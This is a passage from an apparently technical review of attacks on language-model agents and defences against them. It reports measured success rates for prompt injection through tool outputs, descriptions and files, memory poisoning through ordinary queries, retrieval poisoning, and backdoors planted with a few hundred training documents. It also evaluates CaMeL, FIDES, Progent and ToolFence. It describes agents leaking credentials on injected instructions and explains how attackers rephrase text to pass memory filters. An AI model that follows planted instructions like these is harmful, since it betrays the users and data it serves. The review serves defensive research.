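Withdrawing an API feature raises the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent the attack if the API still returns something that depends on the hidden value. For example, if a provider stops returning probabilities but keeps logit bias, the model's choice of token still depends on the logits. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the attacker then needed about 15 times as many queries. All of their attacks used logit bias to probe the logits, so removing it as well stops those attacks. If the provider first subtracts the highest logit, this removes the constant that Chen and Gong recovered.

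Google's fine-tuning limits removed a signal that the guided search needed, but attackers can still use the random search, which succeeded 44% and 61% of the time on the two models tested. Screening examples individually mainly increases the expertise an attacker needs, without removing a signal or adding queries. Withdrawing prefilling takes away an attacker's control over the first words of an answer, and the attacker cannot regain it with more queries to the same model. An attacker who would accept the harmful answer from any model can still use one that allows prefilling.

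## Experiments on where malicious text enters an agent

An outsider who can't change a model's settings can still influence it through the text its agent reads. The value of closing one channel for this text depends on how well the same attack would work through the others. Most benchmarks don't allow that comparison, because they test a single channel or use different attacks for each one.

### The same text in two places

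In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that put text in a tool's output with attacks that put the same text in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with simulated tools, and gave each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. For each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they changed where the text appeared but kept the text, the task, the available tools and the test for success the same.

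For some models, the success rate depended heavily on where the malicious text was placed. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 8.8% of attempts through the tool's output and 74.6% through its description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 through outputs succeeded, but 29.4% of those through descriptions did. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, which model was safer depended on the channel tested.

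The averages can also be used to estimate the effect of closing a channel. An attacker who can use both channels, and picks the better one for each model and set of tasks, succeeds 46.5% of the time. That rate falls to 31.5% if the developer closes outputs, leaving only descriptions, and to 37.5% if the developer closes descriptions instead. The average number of attempts per success rises from about 2.2 to 3.2 in the first case and 2.7 in the second, which would hardly hinder an attacker who can try several times.

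For individual models, the same limit can have a much larger effect or none. The table gives attempts per successful attack, calculated from each model's average rates.

| Model | Both channels open | Outputs closed | Descriptions closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.3 | 1.3 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 15 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | No success in 403 attempts |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

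As in the attack-tree example, closing a channel helps only if the attacker would otherwise have used it. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B is closer to the typical case. Its two channels are about equally weak, so closing only one helps little.

The extreme cases also distort the averages. Testing only outputs underestimated the success rate through the worse channel by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median underestimate was only 1.4 points. Most of the average came from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the two models that had looked safest, and without them it falls to 2.1 points. Testing outputs alone was badly misleading for those two models, but it came close to finding the worst case for most of the others.

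A developer can partly predict which channel will be weaker. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict a model's weaker channel on the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. Predictions based on one provider's models did not work well for another's, so developers have to test the model they use. All these rates are probably low estimates, because the experiments used identical text in both channels to isolate the effect of location, while a real attacker would write different text for a description than for an output.

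Zhao and colleagues found that five undefended models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks through web pages and local files. On average, they resisted 62.10% of attacks on one benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, 75.86% on another, and 56.67% of attacks through skill files. Each benchmark used its own attacks, so these differences don't show that descriptions are a weaker channel. In the test that matched the text across channels, descriptions were slightly safer on average. Developers may have trained recent models mainly against injections in tool outputs, the best-known kind, leaving them less resistant to injections in descriptions. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash fit that explanation, though the experiment did not test it.

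### Who can use each channel

Attacks that succeed equally often can differ in how hard they are to carry out. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email and wait for an agent to read it. To control a tool's description, an attacker has to supply the tool and persuade people to connect it, or take over a tool people already use. An attacker who can publish web pages but can't change a tool's description succeeds against Gemini-3-Flash only 8.8% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash is much safer than GPT-4.1 against that attacker, but more vulnerable to a malicious tool supplier.

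The supplier also has more options, because whoever runs a tool usually writes both its description and its output. A company could write its own descriptions for every outside tool, but the supplier's text would still reach the agent through the output whenever it called one. Writing those descriptions would be wasted effort in defending GPT-4.1.

A supplier who gets a tool into wide use can also spread the high initial cost over many targets, because the supplier can reach every agent that loads the tool, including agents that never call it. The experiment measured only how often an attack worked once the text had arrived, so it doesn't show which attacker has the lower cost per success.

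### Defenses that cover one channel

Some defenses leave a channel open but try to make the model treat what arrives through it as data. A common technique is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. Another is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Sakib and colleagues tested both techniques, along with a filter that withholds tools from the agent, on three models with the banking tasks.

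| Defense | Attack success through outputs | Attack success through descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filter tools, taking descriptions into account | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request gave outputs some protection, raising the average number of attempts per success from 5.5 to 9.6, but it did not protect descriptions. A malicious supplier would have used the description anyway, so this defense would not have increased the number of attempts that attacker needed. Sakib and colleagues say both prompt-based defenses substantially reduced attacks through outputs, but marking the text lowered success by less than one point, which is too little to count as protection.

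The filter stopped every attack by withholding the attacker's tool, so the agent read neither the tool's description nor its output. This limited where the attacker could act by closing both channels. But the filter also withheld tools that the agents needed, and they completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. A more accurate filter might avoid much of that loss.

### Files, settings and terminal output

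Coding agents read from more places than AgentDojo's simulated tools provide. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that gives command-line agents 40 realistic jobs, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and writing documentation. They planted 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Each job ran in an isolated container.

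In one run, GPT-4o-mini had to remove insecure cryptography from a project. The output of its first command contained a fake audit notice with an instruction to check the project's cloud credentials before changing any code. The agent read the credentials and copied them into a project file before returning to its task. Notices like this are hard for an agent to dismiss because real development work includes many preliminary checks and requirements.

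Over 26,220 undefended runs with 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language model that judged the transcripts, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for concrete damage. The judge's rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but its runs often ended early because of a spending cap, so the result is weak evidence about its resistance. GPT-5 followed the attacker's instructions in 26.3% of runs, often treating them as a necessary part of the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

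*INFUSE* labels each attack with the channel it used, which would allow a comparison like the one between outputs and descriptions. But Nguyen and colleagues report success rates by model, job and type of harm, not by channel. The benchmark also can't be used to determine whether the position of the malicious text matters, since 50 of the 56 attacks add it at the end of the host material.

The results by job give indirect evidence about exposure. Attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time during a technical-writing job and 49.9% during a file-organization job, but only 4.6% during image processing. In the jobs with the highest rates, the agent had to explore its surroundings and read material before acting, so a developer might reduce an agent's exposure considerably by telling it exactly which files to use. This is a guess, because the jobs differed in many other ways and Nguyen and colleagues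 chose the five they examined closely after seeing their high rates.

The software around the model mattered too. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple command-line program and repeated them with the same model and job in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Part of that drop may be chance, since they replayed only attacks that had succeeded once. Even so, an attacker who develops an attack on a test setup can't count on it working in a product.

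Marking untrusted text worked much better here than in the banking tests. On a selection of especially vulnerable jobs, where attacks on five models succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defense, marking lowered the rate by 32.5 percentage points. The markers named the kind of source, such as a file, and a reminder not to obey instructions from untrusted data followed every observation. A stronger set of instructions lowered the success rate to 14.3%, so an attacker needed about seven attempts per success, up from fewer than two without a defense. These instructions put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to obey nothing else, and repeated that rule after each observation.

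The defense may have worked better here because these agents receive everything from the environment as command output, so it could cover every entry point in the same way. A tool description, by contrast, reaches the model by a separate path. The particular models and wording could also explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand and did not adapt them to the defenses, and the instructions lowered Gemma-3-12B's task performance by 16.9 points. Paraphrasing the incoming text instead of marking it lowered the average attack success rate by only 16.3 points and made two of the five models slightly more vulnerable.

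### Planting memories through ordinary questions

Text in a file or a web page usually affects only the current task, unless the agent saves it as a memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that denying outsiders direct access to an agent's stored memories isn't enough to keep attackers out if the agent writes its own memories.

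The MINJA attack assumes an agent whose users all share one memory. The agent saves each question with the reasoning it used to answer, then retrieves a few similar records (three to five in the experiments) as examples when it answers a new question. An attacker with an ordinary account asks questions that lead the agent to record false reasoning, for instance that one patient's records are now stored under another patient's number. The attacker then gradually shortens the questions until they look routine, while the false reasoning remains in the stored answers. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those examples and looks up the wrong person.

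The attacker used only 10 or 15 questions for each target. Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the records the attacker tried to insert entered the agent's memory, and the attack then succeeded on 76.8% of later questions about the target. The success rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers in one hospital database to 98.9% for products in a simulated shop.

Giving each user a separate memory would close this route. Dong and colleagues correctly object that an attacker could still hijack somebody's account, but the attack would be much harder. When users share a memory, a dozen questions from any account can affect everyone who asks about the target, whereas separate memories would force the attacker to break into each victim's account. That break-in may already give the attacker access to whatever they wanted.

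Filtering the questions did much worse. A detector with instructions written for this attack caught 131 of 135 malicious questions in one medical setting, but none of the 135 in the shop. A detector with a general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of the 135 in the shop and 123 of the 135 in the medical setting, where it also wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

### How much a full memory helps

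The records that MINJA plants compete with legitimate ones for a few places among the retrieved examples. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent whose memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to 6.67% with the six records on GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

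That is a large effect for six records, but the attacker was weak. The test covered only one pair of patients and began with two malicious questions. Using four made little difference, probably because the agent retrieved records by comparing their spelling with the doctor's question, and legitimate questions about the patient were a closer match than the attacker's.

Dong and colleagues had tested a stronger attacker against a memory with more honest records. When they increased the number of unrelated harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second database and in the shop, it stayed above 80%. Honest records are therefore an unreliable defense. They help when they resemble the questions the attacker cares about. A developer could arrange this for a few important topics, but hardly for everything an assistant might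 remember.

An attacker may not need an account. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested personal assistants that process incoming email and calendar invitations and save what seems useful. Each assistant already had memories from a simulated working week. The attacker sent one disguised message, such as a notice that a colleague had a new email address, and waited for the user to ask for something related. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the malicious content, and the average activation rate was about 60% when the user later made a matching request.

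These attacks required far less access than MINJA, since strangers can send messages to the user's inbox. Memory systems that rewrote incoming text before saving it were somewhat harder to poison, because the rewriting sometimes lost the attacker's instruction or made it less likely to match a later request. This protection was unintended, and a clearer message would presumably survive rewriting more often.

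### Restricting what an agent saves and recalls

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two popular agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saves less to memory and consults its long-term memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. The table shows averages over the five types of attack that apply to both agents, and its last row is calculated from the results for each type.

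| Stage of the attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent saves the malicious entry | 34% | 68% |
| A saved entry affects a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both happen | 5% | 44% |

An attacker would need about 19 attempts per success against OpenClaw and just over two against Hermes. The stricter saving policy halves the success rate, while the difference in how the agents use saved entries reduces it by a factor of nearly four. Developers who treat memory attacks mainly as a problem of what gets saved may be neglecting the more effective limit, which is on how agents use saved entries.

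The comparison is imperfect because the agents differ in other ways, and because many of the tests gave the malicious text straight to the model, labeled as untrusted, instead of passing it through a real tool. OpenClaw may also be safer partly because it uses its memory less, which would make it less helpful. Dash and colleagues argue that the same features that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison.

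Unlike OpenClaw, Hermes can save the steps of a finished task as a reusable procedure, which gives attackers another channel. Attackers got a malicious step into such procedures 58.33% of the time. Since Hermes can also revise a procedure after using it, later versions may build on the malicious step. A developer can close this channel by not letting the agent write its own procedures, as in OpenClaw, but the agent would then learn less from experience.

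Existing detectors of prompt injection don't make up for loose memory rules. The best one that Dash and colleagues tried, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, caught 84.44% of attacks containing recognizable commands or similar warning signs, but only 42.50% of attacks that merely stated a plausible falsehood or described a made-up precedent. Adapting the detector to memory attacks didn't help. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave out the commands, but this makes the attack less likely to work on OpenClaw, where the agent saved only 8.33% of plain false facts.

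Torres and colleagues propose judging each possible memory by its source and content. In the middle of their three saving policies, a language model scores the origin o (1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender), the trustworthiness r, the usefulness u and the type t (1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact). Ordinary code then admits the entry only if

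0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

The formula blocks an instruction from an untrusted sender because it scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 on the second test. If the attacker presents the same request as a description of the office workflow, it scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and passes. The colleague's new email address scores only 0.08 on that test, and it also passes the first test if the model rates the address as essential, even with no trust in the sender. An attacker could therefore get the message through by rephrasing it, and may also be able to influence the model's scores.

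The strictest policy rejects any entry that the model flags as potentially redirecting communications or changing the agent's behavior, and a second model checks for signs that the attack has misled the first. Under any policy, a separate screen can check memories again when the agent retrieves them and drop those that contain instructions from untrusted sources or contradict trusted information. This second check could catch the false address if the first missed it. Torres and colleagues report that their defenses greatly reduced the attack's success while keeping the assistants useful. Because the defenses still depend on models' classifications, the natural next test would be against an adaptive attacker who writes messages to mislead those models.

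A more basic problem with checking entries one at a time is that an attacker can divide a falsehood among several of them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 1,227 test cases. Without a defense, poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended behavior in 54.67% to 66.87% of cases on ten models. Consistency checks when entries were saved greatly reduced attacks that put the whole falsehood in one entry, but they were much less reliable when the attacker split it up or wrote an entry that mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

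As with screening fine-tuning data, checking each entry on its own can miss an attack divided among several. One entry might record that a company has two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third its address. Each could be true and useful, and the harm appears only when the agent reads them together and sends its work to the attacker. A check at retrieval can at least examine the entries together. Checking them individually still makes the attack somewhat harder, because the attacker has to get several entries saved and then retrieved for the same request.

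### A few documents in a large collection

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents too large for it to read. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program retrieves a handful of documents that seem relevant to each question. An outsider who can add only a few documents to the collection can often control the model's answers to targeted questions. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five malicious texts for each question they targeted, in databases containing millions of texts, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

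The size of the collection offered so little protection because the model saw only the top few search results. Each malicious text had to match the question closely enough for the search program to retrieve it, and then lead the model to give a false answer. Millions of irrelevant documents don't displace it from those results. As with MINJA, the attacker's share of the retrieved material matters far more than the attacker's share of everything stored.

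The attack takes more work as the attacker targets more questions, since each question needs its own texts. Corrupting one answer about a product can take five texts, while corrupting a thousand unrelated answers might take five thousand. A developer can make the attack less effective, though still possible, by retrieving more documents than the attacker is likely to have planted. Restricting who may add documents, or how many results can come from one source, more directly limits the attacker's ability to plant texts and have them retrieved.

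### Poisoned training data

Training data is the earliest place where an outsider's text can enter. The model learns from all the documents there, not just a few selected by a search program, so a larger dataset might dilute the attacker's contribution. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

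Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their proportion.

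A limit set as a share of the data can therefore weaken as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer allows any one outside source to supply at most 0.001% of the text. For the largest model in the experiment, a source could still supply about six times as much poisoned text as the attack needed. If the dataset were ten times larger, the source could supply about sixty times the amount originally needed, while the number of documents required for the attack might hardly change.

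A cap on the number of documents makes more sense. If the developer accepts at most ten from each website, an attacker needs at least 25 websites to place 250 documents. This is still affordable, but it takes more work and leaves more traces than using one site. The experiment used a simple and fairly harmless behavior, and models far larger than 13 billion parameters might respond differently. Until someone tests them, a developer should not rely on the volume of clean data for protection.

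## Tool permissions and data-flow rules: guarantees and benchmark tests

Since no filter catches every malicious instruction, some designers assume that the model will receive such instructions and follow them. They put ordinary code between the model and its tools to limit what the model can do when this happens.

### One request, step by step

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example plan that would suit a request to find Bob's email address in a team's general channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

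The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a three-line program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel's messages, has the other model extract Bob's address from them, and sends the message to that address. The planner never reads the channel, so nothing posted there can change the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them. The second line passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. If a stranger has posted an instruction to forward the company's files, that instruction may completely control the model's answer, but the answer can still only be an address. The interpreter stores this address in a variable and labels it as untrusted.

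Before the third line runs, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the plan, and that every call the agent makes passes the policy. If the plan contains a choice that depends on outside text, the attacker may influence which branch runs, but the planner wrote both branches. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the text and however many times they try, as long as the user's request is honest, the interpreter works and the developer has labeled the sources correctly.

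The attacker can still change the value of a variable. A post claiming that Bob has a new address could redirect the message if the policy allows it. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy that forbids direct messages to any untrusted recipient. It would stop this attack, but it would also block the message when the address is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a looser policy to a similar request, requiring only the subject and body to be trusted. The email then goes out with the right wording to whatever address the quarantined model found.

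*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL blocks an altered recipient address, but it does so only if the policy checks the recipient or who may read the data. Checking who may read the data is a useful compromise because it can let an agent send a harmless sentence, but not a confidential file, to an unverified address.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner has to set the steps in advance. It can't do this for a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the list determines which tools the agent needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents.

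*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which the planner chooses each step after the previous one. FIDES relies on taint tracking, in which untrusted data carries a label that passes to everything the agent derives from it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. A model's output takes on the labels of all the model's input, since nobody can tell which part influenced it.

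Two rules then apply before each tool call. The agent may base a consequential action only on trusted data, and may send information only to people allowed to read it. A developer can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to quote a web page.

Under these rules, reading a single email would stop the agent from doing anything consequential for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and giving the planner only the variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the variable's contents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES and CaMeL both use a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

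Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two starting states contain the same public data, running the same sequence of steps on both produces states that also contain the same public data, even if their secrets differ. So no sequence of steps can copy a secret into public data. But the choice of sequence can depend on a secret, and the proof does not cover what an observer learns from that choice.

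Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off and, by the researchers' count, never with the rules on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the rules on. The researchers discounted cases in which a rule had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only some text, though a user might well count altered text as a successful attack. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real developer has to guess where attacks will come from.

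Averaged over AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, the basic agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks and FIDES with its rules on completed 50%. Most of the loss came from the difficulty of working with variables. Even with the rules off, FIDES completed only 61%, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. When the researchers applied the rules to the basic agent, it completed 42%, so hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete more tasks under the same rules. FIDES also did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

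*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers which earlier inputs influenced each tool call, instead of assuming that all of them did, so that the agent can complete more tasks. On AgentDojo, attack success fell to 3% and the agent completed about 1% fewer tasks. The inference can be wrong, so AgentArmor offers less certainty than FIDES.

### Permissions for a single task

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), gives the agent a list of permitted tool calls for each task. This is more precise than Meta's Rule of Two, which removes a whole ability for the session.

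In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a particular email. A language model writes a policy for this request that allows one search, for that email's sender and subject. The email contains instructions to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts the posts to that name.

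A solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change requires approval. If a malicious email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose adding permission to send email, but the change has no effect until someone approves it. Progent therefore guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, although the permissions it already has may still allow harm.

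With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which also tests injected instructions, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent maintained its performance on ordinary tasks in both benchmarks. But they configured Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee did not contribute to these results. The results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%. Human review reduced attack success to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would recognize a malicious address and refuse unrestricted payments.

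Progent can restrict an argument to certain values, but it doesn't track where a value came from. If the policy permits a payment to any recipient, an attacker can redirect the money without using a forbidden tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by specifying a permitted source for each sensitive argument. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the account number has to come from that file, and a number from an unrelated email is rejected. If the attacker wrote the bill, however, the number comes from the permitted source and the payment goes through.

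ToolFence also limits how often the agent may use a permission and at what stage of the task. When a necessary permission is missing, a separate language model can grant it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 64.3%. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on sources and values in a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, compared with 45.4% for an undefended agent.

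### A model that always obeys the attacker

The most direct way to test such rules is to assume that the model is fully compromised. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) did this in a simulation with 13 tasks and 12 tools. The simulated model always follows the attacker's instructions, tries every attack in a library with every variation, and repeatedly requests approval from a human reviewer. Defenses that rely on warnings, marked text or a detector failed every time. The table compares four sets of rules enforced by code. Severe actions include running system commands, changing industrial settings and sending out confidential data.

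| Rule | Attack variants allowed, out of 33 | Episodes with a successful attack | Episodes with a severe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow-list of tools | 27 | 92% | 62% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 | 92% | 62% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 | 62% | 8% |
| Only calls the user's request authorizes, and no confidential data sent out | 1 | 23% | 0% |

The simple checks blocked nine more variants than the allow-list but gave no extra protection, because this attacker could always find a variant that still worked. The strictest rule did much better, but Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that it uses the same definition of an authorized call as the scoring, which partly explains the result. A real system would have to work out what the user had authorized.

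They also tested two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, against fixed attacks. Under the strictest rule, the models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Every success came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false pressure report to a file it was allowed to edit.

Under the strictest rule, trying again hardly helped the attacker. For the larger model, the researchers calculated a success rate of 8% for one attempt and 8% within ten, assuming the attacker picks the most effective type of injection. The rate rose from 77% to 85% with only a warning in the prompt, and from 44% to 60% with both a warning and marked text. If the strictest rule puts most goals out of reach, the rate should stay flat. But adding a detector to the warning and marked text also kept the larger model's rate at 0%, and nobody had designed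 an attack to fool that detector. A flat rate against fixed attacks therefore doesn't prove that a defense sets a firm limit.

### What the benchmark scores establish

The table compares the main results, with figures before and after adding the defense.

| Defense and model | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | Li and colleagues |
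| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Similar | Shi and colleagues |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Strictest rule, Qwen2.5-7B | Own 13 tasks | 86% → 7.7% | 99% → 99% | Aljumaily and colleagues |
| Strictest rule, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Own 13 tasks | 66% → 1.3% | 50% → 71% | Aljumaily and colleagues |

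The smallest model completed more tasks with the rule because the rule blocked the unauthorized calls it often made. The results can't otherwise be used to rank the defenses, since the models, attacks and scoring differ. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which means it kept 92% of the agent's usefulness. It kept only 65% in a test by Li and colleagues, who have a competing system. They also found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long to run as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long.

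The same study by Aljumaily and colleagues shows that testing only with fixed attacks can hide the benefit of stricter argument checks. In tests on real models, fixed attacks succeeded in 10% of episodes with simple checks and 9% with stricter ones on the smaller model, and in 21% and 22% on the larger one. In the simulation, an adaptive attacker who could vary the arguments over 25 attempts succeeded 85% of the time against the simple checks and 31% against the stricter ones.

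Some fixed attacks have also become too easy to resist. The undefended models that Zhao and colleagues tested already resisted the great majority of injections through web pages and local files, so ClawGuard's perfect score on those benchmarks is only a small improvement. On the harder benchmarks, which used malicious tool descriptions and skill files, models with ClawGuard resisted between 86.67% and 94.21% of attacks on average.

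Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including text that told the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even though Progent approved every expansion of permissions. This is stronger evidence than a fixed list of attacks provides, but three methods are far from exhaustive.

A proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided that its assumptions hold. FIDES's score of zero on AgentDojo mainly confirms that the software applies its rules correctly, while the proof is the reason to expect zero against a new wording. The proof gives no protection against attacks outside its assumptions, and a benchmark that omits those attacks doesn't measure how often they work.

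### What an attacker can do within the rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of three emails. FIDES lets the quarantined model write the summary and the agent send it, but one of the emails could make the quarantined model omit something or write something false. Costa and colleagues reply that a developer can require trusted arguments as well, but this would block the summary because the emails are untrusted.

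Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text answers or attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the user to a different legitimate hotel, because whoever controls the hotel information could change it directly, and even a person might not notice. This reasoning is good when the attacker controls all the information, but weaker when one stranger's email distorts a summary of messages from other people.

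The same problem affects actions. If a user asks for a calendar event to be created when an email proposes a meeting, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and then extract the details, which lets an attacker put a fake meeting in the calendar. *APEX* (2026) describes attacks of this kind as ones where the task authorizes both the action and the data, as when a user asks the agent to reply based on a thread containing the attacker's text. It excludes them because the gap lies in the user's own authorization. That correctly identifies the source of the problem, but few users would realize they had authorized a false reply.

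Aljumaily and colleagues rate the severity of a false report at only 3 out of 10 because their scale depends on the tool, not on what the agent writes with it. A false pressure reading in a real plant could be much more serious. They advise operators who consider such errors more severe to send more of these writes to a human reviewer.

#### Chains of permitted steps

Several permitted steps can add up to something the user would have refused. For example, an agent allowed to copy files into a project folder and publish that folder could make a private file public. FIDES can stop this because it also labels what the tools write, as long as the labels stay attached to the copied file. Labels don't help when no secret data moves, as when an agent makes ten small payments that are each within the limit.

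ToolFence's stages and caps on use address such cases. On a set of proposed calls from AgentDojo's banking tasks, permissions that checked only the tool accepted 89% of unauthorized calls. Also checking the source reduced this to 85%, then checking the stage reduced it to 45%, and capping use reduced it to 6%. Li and colleagues added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the set, so the size of the last two drops partly reflects the examples they chose.

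AgentLAB's attacks spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. On Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 35.2% against CaMeL and 76.3% without a defense. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary to the task, so that the model reviewing permissions grants too much. The designers of these attacks refined them in advance and then left the text unchanged. An attacker who adapted them to ToolFence would probably succeed more often.

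Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules that apply to a whole plan. For example, a security team might require the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The extended system turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path, to look for violations. It can do this before the agent calls any tool because CaMeL's plan exists in advance. The check can catch a missing or misplaced step, but someone still has to write the right rule, and its simplified treatment of loops can block some safe plans.

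#### Leaks through timing and errors

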